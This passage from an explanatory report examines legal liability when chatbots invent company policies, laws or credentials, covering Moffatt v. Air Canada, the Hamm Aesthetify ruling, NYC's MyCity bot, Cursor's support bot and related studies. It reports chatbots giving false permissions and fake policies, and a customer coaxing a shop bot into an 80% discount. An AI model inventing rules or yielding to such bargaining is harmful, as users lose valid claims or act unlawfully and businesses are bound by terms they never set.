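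The participants in the third group also had no choice about searching, and had to upload a screenshot to prove they had searched. Ding's participants could choose whether to look, and seldom did. A company has a reason not to encourage users to look, because people in both groups with search results rated the AI system lower overall, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the group without.

### Legal advice from a model and from a lawyer

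These experiments used general questions, but *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) studied legal advice, where an invented authority can do more damage. ChatGPT and three lawyers answered 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Members of the public then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

When 50 people did not know who had written the answers, they rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74, a medium-sized effect of 0.55 standard deviations. A repeat with 78 people found a smaller effect of 0.37. The preference disappeared in a group of 50 who knew who had written each answer, with averages of 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers, so knowing that a model had written the advice did not put people off. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of text apart better than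 chance, so readers may have liked the model's style even where they could recognise it.

The lawyers were unpaid, and one was also one of the researchers, so paying clients might receive fuller or clearer advice. The ratings also measure confidence in the advice, not its accuracy.

In one case, a father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated this title and described an offence of causing unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer answered that the ticket presumably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section prohibits. A lay reader might well prefer the model's answer because it confirms the wording of the question instead of correcting it. The case also shows that an invented authority can begin with the user's mistake.

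In the other, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence. The model cited two planning statutes and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that the national rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas, so the homeowner might not need permission. Someone who followed the model's advice could give up a fence that the law allowed.

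### Giving up a valid claim

Research on unenforceable contract terms addresses this kind of loss. A landlord can put a clause that the law forbids in a lease, and a court will ignore it, but a tenant who doesn't know this may obey it. A study by Furth-Matzkin found at least one such clause in 51 of 70 Massachusetts leases. About half of the tenants who had a problem with their rental said they then looked at the lease.

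In her 2019 experiments, Furth-Matzkin asked Massachusetts residents to imagine renting a flat in Boston and gave each of them one of three leases. One accepted the landlord's liability for damage caused by negligence, one did not mention liability, and one denied it, which state law does not allow. The participants then read that they had reported a leaking roof, that the landlord had done nothing for two months, and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair. Massachusetts law required the landlord to pay, regardless of what the lease said.

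| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease denies liability (void) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair (397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would only contact the landlord (same people) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web before answering (same people) | 66% | 91% | 57% |

The relevant comparison for invented policies is between the void clause and silence, because a tenant with a silent lease has received no false information. The gap in willingness to pay is only seven percentage points, and Furth-Matzkin's statistical tests compare all three leases at once, so they do not show that the void clause did more harm than silence. Much of the contrast comes from the lease that stated the tenant's rights correctly. The effect on belief is far clearer, because with some 35 people per lease, a drop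 from 72% to 32% is much too large to be due to chance.

The void clause also discouraged people from looking up the answer. Furth-Matzkin offered this second group of participants a $2 bonus, which doubled their pay, for correctly working out whether the landlord had to pay, and let them use any source. Nearly everyone with a silent lease searched the web, but only 57% of those with the void clause did. The rest seem to have accepted the false rule, and just 6% of them got the answer right. Among those who searched, 52% of people with the void clause got it right, compared with 73% of people with a silent lease. Participants chose whether to search, so part of the difference between those who searched and those who didn't may reflect what they already believed.

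A third experiment, with 405 people, tested a remedy. Without legal information, 22% of those who read the void clause would have paid for the repair themselves. When the researcher told participants that the law makes landlords liable and that no lease can change this, the figure was 5%, and the differences between the three leases were no longer significant. The share who expected to win in court after reading the void clause rose from 25% to 74%. Participants were given a short, clear and relevant correction that they had good reason to believe. Someone who reads an invented policy in a chatbot's answer has to suspect that it is wrong and then find the correction themselves.

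All three experiments used imaginary losses, and people may fight harder for their own $200. A lease also differs from a chatbot's answer because tenants sign it and may feel they have agreed to its terms. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, reports that most people consider agreement to standard terms less meaningful than agreement to negotiated ones, yet would hold consumers strictly to both. A customer who reads a rule in a chat window has agreed to nothing, and so probably feels less bound by it.

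Lease research covers only rules that work against the reader, but in *Moffatt*, the best-known chatbot dispute, the rule favoured the passenger. He spent money because of it, and the tribunal found his reliance reasonable. When the airline refused the refund, he discovered the error and had a reason to sue. A customer who reads an invented rule against her, such as a refund deadline that has supposedly passed, drops her claim and may never learn that it was valid. Court records are therefore likely to contain many more false promises than false refusals, even if chatbots invent both equally often.

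### Are rules more persuasive than other false statements?

Most of this evidence cannot show that an appeal to authority is especially persuasive. To isolate that effect, an experiment would have to present the same false content with and without an official source, or compare a false rule with an equally plausible false fact. Ding's and Li's experiments varied the links attached to an answer, but the links led to web pages of every kind, and citing a news article is not much like citing a statute.

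*The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) comes closest to isolating the effect. Participants read about a harsh consumer policy, presented either as a standard contract term or as a company policy on the firm's website. They were more likely to consider the policy legally enforceable and morally defensible when it appeared in the contract, and more likely to object when it appeared on the website. A second sample from the general population gave the same result. Where people read a rule can therefore change how binding it seems, even when its content stays the same. The result also suggests that the lease experiments overstate the power of an invented company policy, since a chatbot's answer resembles the website more than the contract. It is less informative about invented statutes, which purport to be law in their own right.

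A vaccine question in Li and Aral's experiment provides similar evidence. Google's answer said that a booster every ten years is recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited recommended boosters for a much wider age range. This misreported guideline counts as an invented authority in the sense used here. References did not significantly raise trust in the answer, but they had no significant effect on five other questions either, so the result may reflect a generally small effect rather than anything particular to guidelines.

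A chatbot doesn't seem to have much authority of its own. Li and Aral showed two groups identical text and told only one group that AI had generated it. That group trusted the text slightly less, by 0.043 points. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a difference at least that large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. The headline finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is therefore weak. The finding that people are less willing to share AI search results is firmer. Earlier studies reviewed by Schneiders and colleagues have mixed results on whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a person. In some, people follow numerical estimates more closely when they come from an algorithm, and in others, they consider medical advice less reliable if AI was involved.

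General research on AI persuasion does not settle why people believe a rule that does not exist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, but a contest between speakers cannot separate the effect of citing an authority from that of being fluent, well informed or quick to reply.

None of the experiments described above tested whether customers spend money or drop a claim because a company's own chatbot gave them an invented policy. The company's name and logo might add authority that a general-purpose assistant lacks. The experiments also did not include lawyers, who know how to look up a case and have a professional duty to do so. A lawyer who files a fabricated citation may have believed it or may not have checked it, and trust ratings from the public do not show which.

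## Must a company honour a policy its chatbot made up?

A company whose chatbot misstates its policy may have to compensate a customer who relied on the answer. Depending on the legal claim, the compensation can equal the cost of honouring the policy the chatbot stated, or be almost nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known ruling, it equalled that cost.

### The Air Canada decision

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The bot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out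 requests made after the journey.

Moffatt booked the outward flight for $794.98 (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, the return for $845.38. An airline employee also told him by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned when he had to apply. He applied on 17 November, the day before he flew home, and was still writing to the airline in February. An employee then admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay.

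Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated Moffatt's complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. Rivers found all five elements proved. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service. The bot's statement was inaccurate, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to prevent that. Moffatt's reliance on the statement was reasonable because he had no way of knowing that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The reliance caused a loss, since Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if he had known he would pay full price.

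The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also mean that an airline is not liable for what its call-centre staff tell customers. Rivers took the argument to mean, in effect, that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected it because the bot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a bot or an ordinary page. The "separate legal entity" wording is the tribunal's paraphrase, though many later accounts attribute the claim to Air Canada.

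Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement. Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with the price of the same flights at the bereavement fare. The airline gave no figure for that fare, so Rivers accepted the $380 from the phone call and added taxes and airport charges, which Moffatt had left out when he claimed $880. The decision lists every item, but two of its totals don't match the listed amounts.

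| | Sum of the listed items | Total the tribunal used |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Both flights at the bereavement fare | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Difference (damages) | $670.88 | $650.88 |

Both errors reduced Moffatt's award, which should have been $20 higher. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the order came to $812.02. The airline wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered him, but Rivers refused because Moffatt had not accepted it. The chatbot had promised a refund of the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so honouring its answer would have cost the airline the same as the damages.

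### What the ruling leaves open

Air Canada filed no evidence about how its bot worked or whether anyone had tested it. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman criticises the decision for giving so little information about why the airline was negligent. He suggests the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the bot.

The criticism is fair. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its bot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Those points explain why Moffatt could reasonably believe the bot, but they are weak evidence of how carefully the airline had prepared it. Rivers could have given a stronger reason, which is that anyone who compared the bot's answer with the page it linked to would have seen the contradiction.

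The case may not involve a language model. Moffatt received his answer 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the bot predated the availability of generative AI. If so, an employee probably wrote the 90-day sentence, and the airline's fault was a wrong script. Sookman concludes that, in that case, the decision only confirms long-standing law about programmed computers. A customer can also more easily justify relying on a script, because someone at the company chose the words.

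Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part, so the tribunal had no terms to interpret. Sookman points out that companies commonly disclaim liability for hallucinations in their terms of service, and the airline does not seem to have relied on such a clause. Another company might rely on one, but it would have to show that the clause was effective against a consumer.

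The arguments were thin partly because of where Moffatt brought his claim. Lawyers generally do not represent parties before this tribunal, as Daly (2024) noted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private-law scholars. An employee represented the airline, and Daly could not tell whether that person had legal training. In the same discussion, Steve Hedley called the analysis "rather superficial", while Kelvin Low thought the tribunal was clearly right that companies are responsible for their false statements, whatever technology they use to make them. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

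### Contract, authority and mistake

A customer can recover more in contract than in negligent misrepresentation, because a contract claim entitles him to what the company promised. Suppose a shop's chatbot invents a £50 cashback offer and a customer pays £500 for a phone worth £500. If the offer is part of the contract, the shop owes him £50. In misrepresentation, he may get nothing, because the phone is worth what he paid. Moffatt's damages would have been the same under either claim only because the bereavement fare existed and he had missed the chance to get it.

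The promise must form part of the bargain. A refund rule that a bot invents a month after the sale usually comes too late, because the customer had already agreed to pay without it. Under contract law, courts generally consider what a reasonable customer would have understood, so what appeared on the screen matters more than what the company privately intended.

The customer must also show that the bot's promise binds the company. One way is to invoke apparent authority, the rule that binds a business to the acts of an agent it has allowed to appear authorised to act for it. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Anastasia Hinojosa argues that this rule fits chatbots well because the business gives the bot its branding and an official customer-service role, while the customer cannot see which promises the business has authorised. Hinojosa adds that the business is better placed to prevent errors.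 She answers the objection that liability would slow innovation by arguing that businesses should not shift the costs of innovation onto consumers.

Under this rule, the appearance of authority has to come from the business. A shop assistant cannot gain the power to sell stock at a fifth of its price by telling a customer that he has it, and a bot's own assurance should not create authority either. A company would find it hard to disown what its support bot tells customers about refunds, because it put the bot there to answer such questions. It would have a better argument for refusing to honour an extraordinary bargain that the bot offered.

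Agency law normally deals with agents who are people, although Hinojosa sees no need to recognise AI as a legal person. The tribunal in *Moffatt* avoided the question of whether a bot can be an agent by treating it as part of the website, which makes its statements the company's own. That approach is simpler, but it no longer limits the bot to promises it has authority to make, so the company's main defence against an absurd promise is the doctrine of mistake.

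In English law, a buyer cannot hold a seller to a price that the buyer knew, or must have known, was a mistake. If this defence succeeds, there is no contract, and the customer gets back only what they paid. The defence is awkward to apply to a chatbot because a mistake is a false belief, and nobody at the company had any belief about the promise when the bot made it. A court would probably consider what the owner thought the bot could offer and what the customer could see.

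If a chatbot invents a policy that disadvantages a customer, the company's real terms still apply. A customer wrongly told that the refund deadline has passed can still claim the refund if she discovers the error before the real deadline. If she discovers it later, misrepresentation is the more natural claim, and her loss is the refund she would have received.

### The 80% discount

A British dispute from February 2026 shows how much these routes can differ. The known details come from the business owner's anonymous post on a Reddit legal advice forum, so they give only one side. The shop's bot helped visitors navigate the website and could register orders. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, a customer got the bot to offer a 25% discount and then bargained it up to 80%.

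Hinojosa's account of the same post adds that the customer spent an hour on this and that the bot generated a discount code, which the shop's system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. The dispute has not led to any known ruling.

If £8,000 was the full price, the customer expected to pay £1,600, and the discount was worth £6,400.

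| Legal route | What someone must prove | What the customer would get |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The customer: carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Almost nothing, since the deposit has gone back |
| Contract, with apparent authority if needed | The customer: the promise was part of a contract that binds the business | The goods for £1,600, or up to £6,400 in damages |
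| Mistake, as a defence to the contract claim | The business: the customer knew or must have known of the error | The deposit |

The owner seems to have the stronger case. The customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to give 80% off, which suggests that the business did not want to sell at that price. The customer also went ahead after the system had rejected the code. Hinojosa, who wants courts to hold businesses to their bots' promises, accepts that this customer's conduct makes the dispute easier to resolve. If the customer had stopped at 25%, the owner's defence would have been much weaker, because discounts of that size are common.

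The owner may also be able to argue that no contract existed. Many online shops state in their terms that an order is only an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts when it confirms the order or dispatches the goods. If this shop had such a term, the owner could decline the order, though taking a deposit might count as acceptance.

### The insurer whose computer backdated a policy

*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1972, also concerned a customer who gained from a computer's error. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning, he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent sent the cheque on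 to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

By the following Monday, State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. Another division entered his payment in the computer, which automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the reinstatement notice on 10 October and did not tell him until 18 November that he had no cover.

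State Farm argued that the notice resulted from the unavoidable workings of a computer. The court rejected this in a line that lawyers still quote: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It held that State Farm had waived (knowingly given up) its right to refuse cover, because its staff had all the facts before the notice went out. Bockhorst, who had paid six months' premium, was therefore covered against a claim of more than $10,000.

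Bockhorst had good reason to suspect an error when he received a policy that started 44 minutes before his accident. The court did not treat that as decisive, but stressed that he had hidden nothing from the insurer. It distinguished earlier cases in which customers had fraudulently concealed a loss until after the insurer issued the policy. The case suggests that a customer's suspicion may not defeat his claim if the company knows the facts and doesn't correct the error.

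That reasoning does little to help the British customer. He apparently hid nothing from the bot, but the owner was not following the conversation and cancelled the order. State Farm's staff had known about the accident for six weeks before they told Bockhorst that he had no cover. A business owner who read the chat, kept the deposit and stayed silent for a month would be closer to State Farm's position.

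The court also reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. That was true of State Farm's machine, and probably of Air Canada's bot, but it describes a language model poorly. Nobody at a company that uses one writes its answers or can predict them all, so the company could argue that it should not be held responsible for an output that no person chose.

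### A German court rejects the autonomy argument

The German company Aesthetify made this argument in a case that DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares with *Moffatt*. Two doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run the company, which offers beauty treatments. In April 2025, someone asked its website chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said they were and offered to book an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training, so the bot had invented a licence for them. It also gave them two other titles that do not exist in Germany, including "specialists in aesthetic medicine".

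A consumer association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026. The company argued that the bot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. The court replied that the company had decided to put the bot on its website and could influence its answers to customers. After the association's warning letter, the company had added an instruction on how to answer such questions and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The false answers then stopped, which the court took as proof that the company could control what the bot said.

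Aesthetify also pointed out that a contractor had built the bot, and claimed that it was trained only on the company's own website, which made no false claims about the two doctors. This defence failed because the company was responsible for its contractor and the bot was not a third party. The website did advertise the specialist titles of other current and former doctors at the company. The bot may have extended those titles to the two owners, just as a shop's bot might wrongly apply a general returns rule to a personalised mug.

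Finally, the company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and that they check the answers. Sookman had similarly asked in *National Magazine* whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system known to be unreliable. The Hamm court found no basis for assuming such distrust, and reasoned that many consumers trust computers more because they consider machines less prone to error. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling readers that AI had written a text barely changed their trust. This supports the court's refusal to assume distrust, but not its view that many consumers trust computers more.

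The association had less to prove than Moffatt. It had to show that the company had made a misleading statement that could influence customers' decisions, but not that the company had been careless or that any customer had lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. No customer received anything, and the company could hardly have honoured the claims, since its doctors didn't hold the medical title.

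The judgment nevertheless gives some of the explanation that Sookman found lacking in *Moffatt*. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test based on reasonable precautions. People considering cosmetic treatment were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, a false answer was foreseeable, and the later fix had been easy, so the company should have made it before launch. By the same reasoning, an airline that offers bereavement fares should check how its chatbot answers questions about them. A company would be harder to fault for a false answer to a question that nobody could have anticipated.

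The court left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that users provoke with leading questions. The questions to Aesthetify's bot were neutral, whereas the British dispute involved an hour of bargaining. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

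DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling may point to a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Two decisions are little evidence of a trend, especially when one comes from a small-claims tribunal and the other is open to appeal. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care, and the claim against Aesthetify did not depend on whether it had been careless. Neither case shows whether a company that had tested its bot thoroughly would be liable if a customer sued for damages.

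Few other rulings deal with a company's chatbot misinforming its own customers. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026, although California has passed a statute barring defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case by October, but thought the country's courts might well adopt the reasoning in *Moffatt*.

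Some recent rulings concern services that answer questions from the general public. A regional court in Munich treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own content (LG München I, 2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome that ruling as needed accountability in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* But Ivy Liang reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of an AI app.

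### Settling without a court

Companies may also honour a bot's mistake to avoid bad publicity. In 2026, a customer asked BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW X3. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that the dealership's bot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car, and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee later phoned to withdraw the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after CBC News contacted it.

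According to The Drive, the dealership's sales manager blamed an employee's miscommunication for the bot using the loan balance as the purchase price. The customer might have struggled in court. He still had his car, so a misrepresentation claim would probably have paid little, and the dealership could have argued against a contract claim that the price revealed the mistake by matching his loan balance. The dealership was free to pay anyway, but a public body bound by statute may not be.

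Cursor's support bot invented a policy that worked against customers, so nobody wanted the company to honour it. Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who contacted support received an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. "Sam" was a bot, and there was no new policy. According to eWeek, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a security feature.

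Users spread the news on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, replied on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy, blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised. The company was investigating a bug that had logged users out. The bot had made this fault look deliberate by attributing it to an invented policy.

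Goldman describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number, so the cost to Cursor is unclear. A subscriber who left because of the invented rule would have had little to sue for, usually only the inconvenience of changing tools and perhaps part of a subscription fee. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that "Sam" was a bot. If they had known, some might have questioned the policy before cancelling.

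## What happens when a public body or a judge issues the invention?

A public body often cannot honour an answer its chatbot made up, because it has no power to suspend the statute the answer contradicts. The person who relied on the answer therefore usually bears the loss.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the mayor's office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked the bot questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The table shows some of the false answers The Markup reported in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* in March 2024. A housing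 specialist at the charity Legal Services NYC obtained the answers about lockouts and rent.

| Subject | The bot's answer | The actual law |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with housing vouchers | Landlords may refuse them | Landlords may not, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| Tips | Employers may take them | Employers may not, though they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
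| Lockouts | A landlord may lock a tenant out | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limits exist | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised flats |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home may conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this |

In each of these answers the bot invented a permission, and repeating a question did not reliably produce a correct answer. The bot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten Markup staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the bot's advice.

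The city replied that the bot was a pilot and had given thousands of people accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online while staff worked on the errors. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that days later the bot was still telling users that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. The city added a warning not to treat answers as legal or professional advice. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that when reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

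The bot stayed online for almost two more years. In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputed the technology office's claim that over 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors calculated an accuracy rate of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, based on the number of questions asked. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied. These ratings may not be representative, because users asked more than 2,200 questions and people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating. Most of the failures the auditors describe are refusals to answer, which are less dangerous than wrongly telling people that something is allowed. For example, the bot first said it had no information on business waste, then answered the same question in detail.

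Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken the bot down by 4 February.

### Why official advice rarely binds the government

Shortly before the investigation appeared, the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada dispute at a public panel and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government could not risk losing people's trust. But American law also makes it hard for a citizen to win the kind of claim the Air Canada passenger won.

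A person misled by a business can sometimes rely on estoppel, which stops the business from going back on its statement. The leading case on estoppel against the federal government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension for impaired eyesight and drove a school bus. In 1986, he had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. A specialist told him that he would lose it only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay for two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

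The Court ruled against Richmond. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as a statute allows, and the statute denied him the pension for those months. The Court reasoned that if wrong advice could override the statute, officials who disliked a benefit cut could undo it by telling people it didn't apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". He wrote that Congress had already set aside money for pensions, so the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out.

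Suing for damages would not have helped Richmond, who needed a court to hold the government to the rule it had given him. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes misrepresentation, the claim that succeeded against Air Canada. Richmond might not have recovered much anyway. He earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than his average for the previous four years, so even without the $3,993 he was probably better off than if he had received correct advice and turned down the overtime.

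The Court also feared that liability would lead agencies to give less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. It thought it unrealistic to expect hundreds of thousands of employees to make no mistakes. That point is weaker for a chatbot, which is a single system that an agency can test before launch. But one fault in a chatbot can mislead thousands of people, so the government could owe much more.

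*Richmond* concerns federal money, but New York's courts are also strict with people who rely on a city's mistakes. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit it had issued in error, although the developer had already built well above the legal height. A landlord who refused vouchers on the MyCity bot's advice would have a weaker case than that developer, because the developer had a permit.

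People have a better chance when they are resisting a penalty than when they are claiming money. In 1973, the Supreme Court allowed a chemical company facing prosecution for polluting a river to argue that official regulations had misled it. Justice White suggested in *Richmond* that this may have been estoppel. The Court has never expressly held the government estopped, according to *209. Estoppel*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, but it has left open whether serious "affirmative misconduct" by officials might be enough. A restaurant owner fined for refusing cash could try a similar argument, though a chatbot's answer with a warning is a much weaker basis for it than a published regulation.

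### Promises by English public bodies

English courts can hold a public body to a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectations. *Stuck at a Crossroad?* (Young, 2021) describes *Coughlan*, the case that established this. A health authority persuaded Mrs Coughlan and a few other patients to move to Mardon House by promising them a "home for life", then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was an abuse of power.

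The promise must be clear, and it helps if the body made it to a small group of people who then relied on it. Even then, a court may require only that the body take the promise into account. In *Bibi*, a London council promised a homeless family permanent housing within 18 months because it misunderstood its legal duty. The court told the council to bear the promise in mind when allocating homes, but did not order it to house the family.

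A promise that a public body has no power to keep creates no legitimate expectation. If a council's chatbot offered a trader a lower rent for a market stall, the trader might have a claim, because councils can set such rents. If it told a café owner that she could sell alcohol without a licence, she would have no legitimate expectation, because the council has no power to allow that. Local Government Lawyer's *Promises, promises* explains that apparent authority, which can bind a business to its agent's promises, does not bind a council to a promise that its official had no authority to make.

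Judges have found the results uncomfortable. In *Rowland v Environment Agency*, a landowner lost her claim that a stretch of the Thames was private, although the authorities had long treated it as private. Lord Justice May dismissed her appeal "with undisguised reluctance" and called the outcome unjust, according to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers.

### The tax agency's online assistant

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has offered automated answers since 2010. Its Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions and selects an answer that staff wrote in advance, rather than generating one with a language model. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports that the assistant received over five million visits in 2020 and that it often simplifies the law so far that the answer is wrong for some taxpayers.

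*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses one of their examples, in which an employee asks whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool's answer suggests that she can and only later mentions that employees can no longer deduct such expenses. Suppose she misses this, deducts $20,000 and pays tax at 22%. If the IRS audits her, she owes the $4,400 she saved, plus interest. A standard 20% penalty for carelessness would add $880.

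The tool's answer does not bind the IRS, so she has to pay the tax and interest. She may be able to avoid the penalty by arguing that she acted with reasonable cause and in good faith. Cauble thinks her reliance on the tool should count in her favour, but it would not be enough by itself. She could not use the tool's answer to claim a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, because that defence requires a source from an official list that excludes the tool. Taxpayers get automatic relief only when an IRS officer or employee gives them wrong advice in writing, in response to a specific written request.

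The tool's disclaimer states only that the answer is not written advice "within the meaning of section 6404(f)". Few taxpayers would understand that this rules out automatic relief. In *Disclaimers*, Cauble describes a survey in which people read about taxpayers whom the tool had misled. Depending on the scenario, 36% or 49% thought the taxpayer would escape a penalty. When the tool had led someone to pay too much, about half expected the IRS to allow extra time to correct the return, though it does not have to.

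In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a student's parents ask about her swimming scholarship, and the tool tells them it is taxable. Under an IRS ruling, it may be tax-free if the university would not cancel it because of injury. As with other false rules that work against the reader, the family may never discover the error. Blank and Osofsky argue that automated guidance puts people who can't afford a lawyer at a further disadvantage to those who can.

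They propose letting people rely more on guidance that is the same for everyone than on guidance tailored to a user's answers, because the agency has less control over what users enter. Cauble objects that the IRS wrote every question and answer in its tool and can foresee every combination. That isn't true of a language model. She notes that agencies have avoided using generative AI for legal guidance because of the risk of false answers. New York did use it, and gave users an answer that looked tailored to them but that no official had approved.

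Legislatures can protect people who rely on official mistakes. After the Supreme Court rejected one woman's claim for social security benefits, Congress passed a law in 1989 to help people who apply late because of wrong official information. The law covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency, and the tax rule on written advice has a similar limit. Lawmakers may need to amend such rules to clearly cover chatbots.

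### Invented sources in a government report

Officials can also receive invented authorities from their advisers. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a judge in *Amato*, a case about "robodebt", the government's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare payments.

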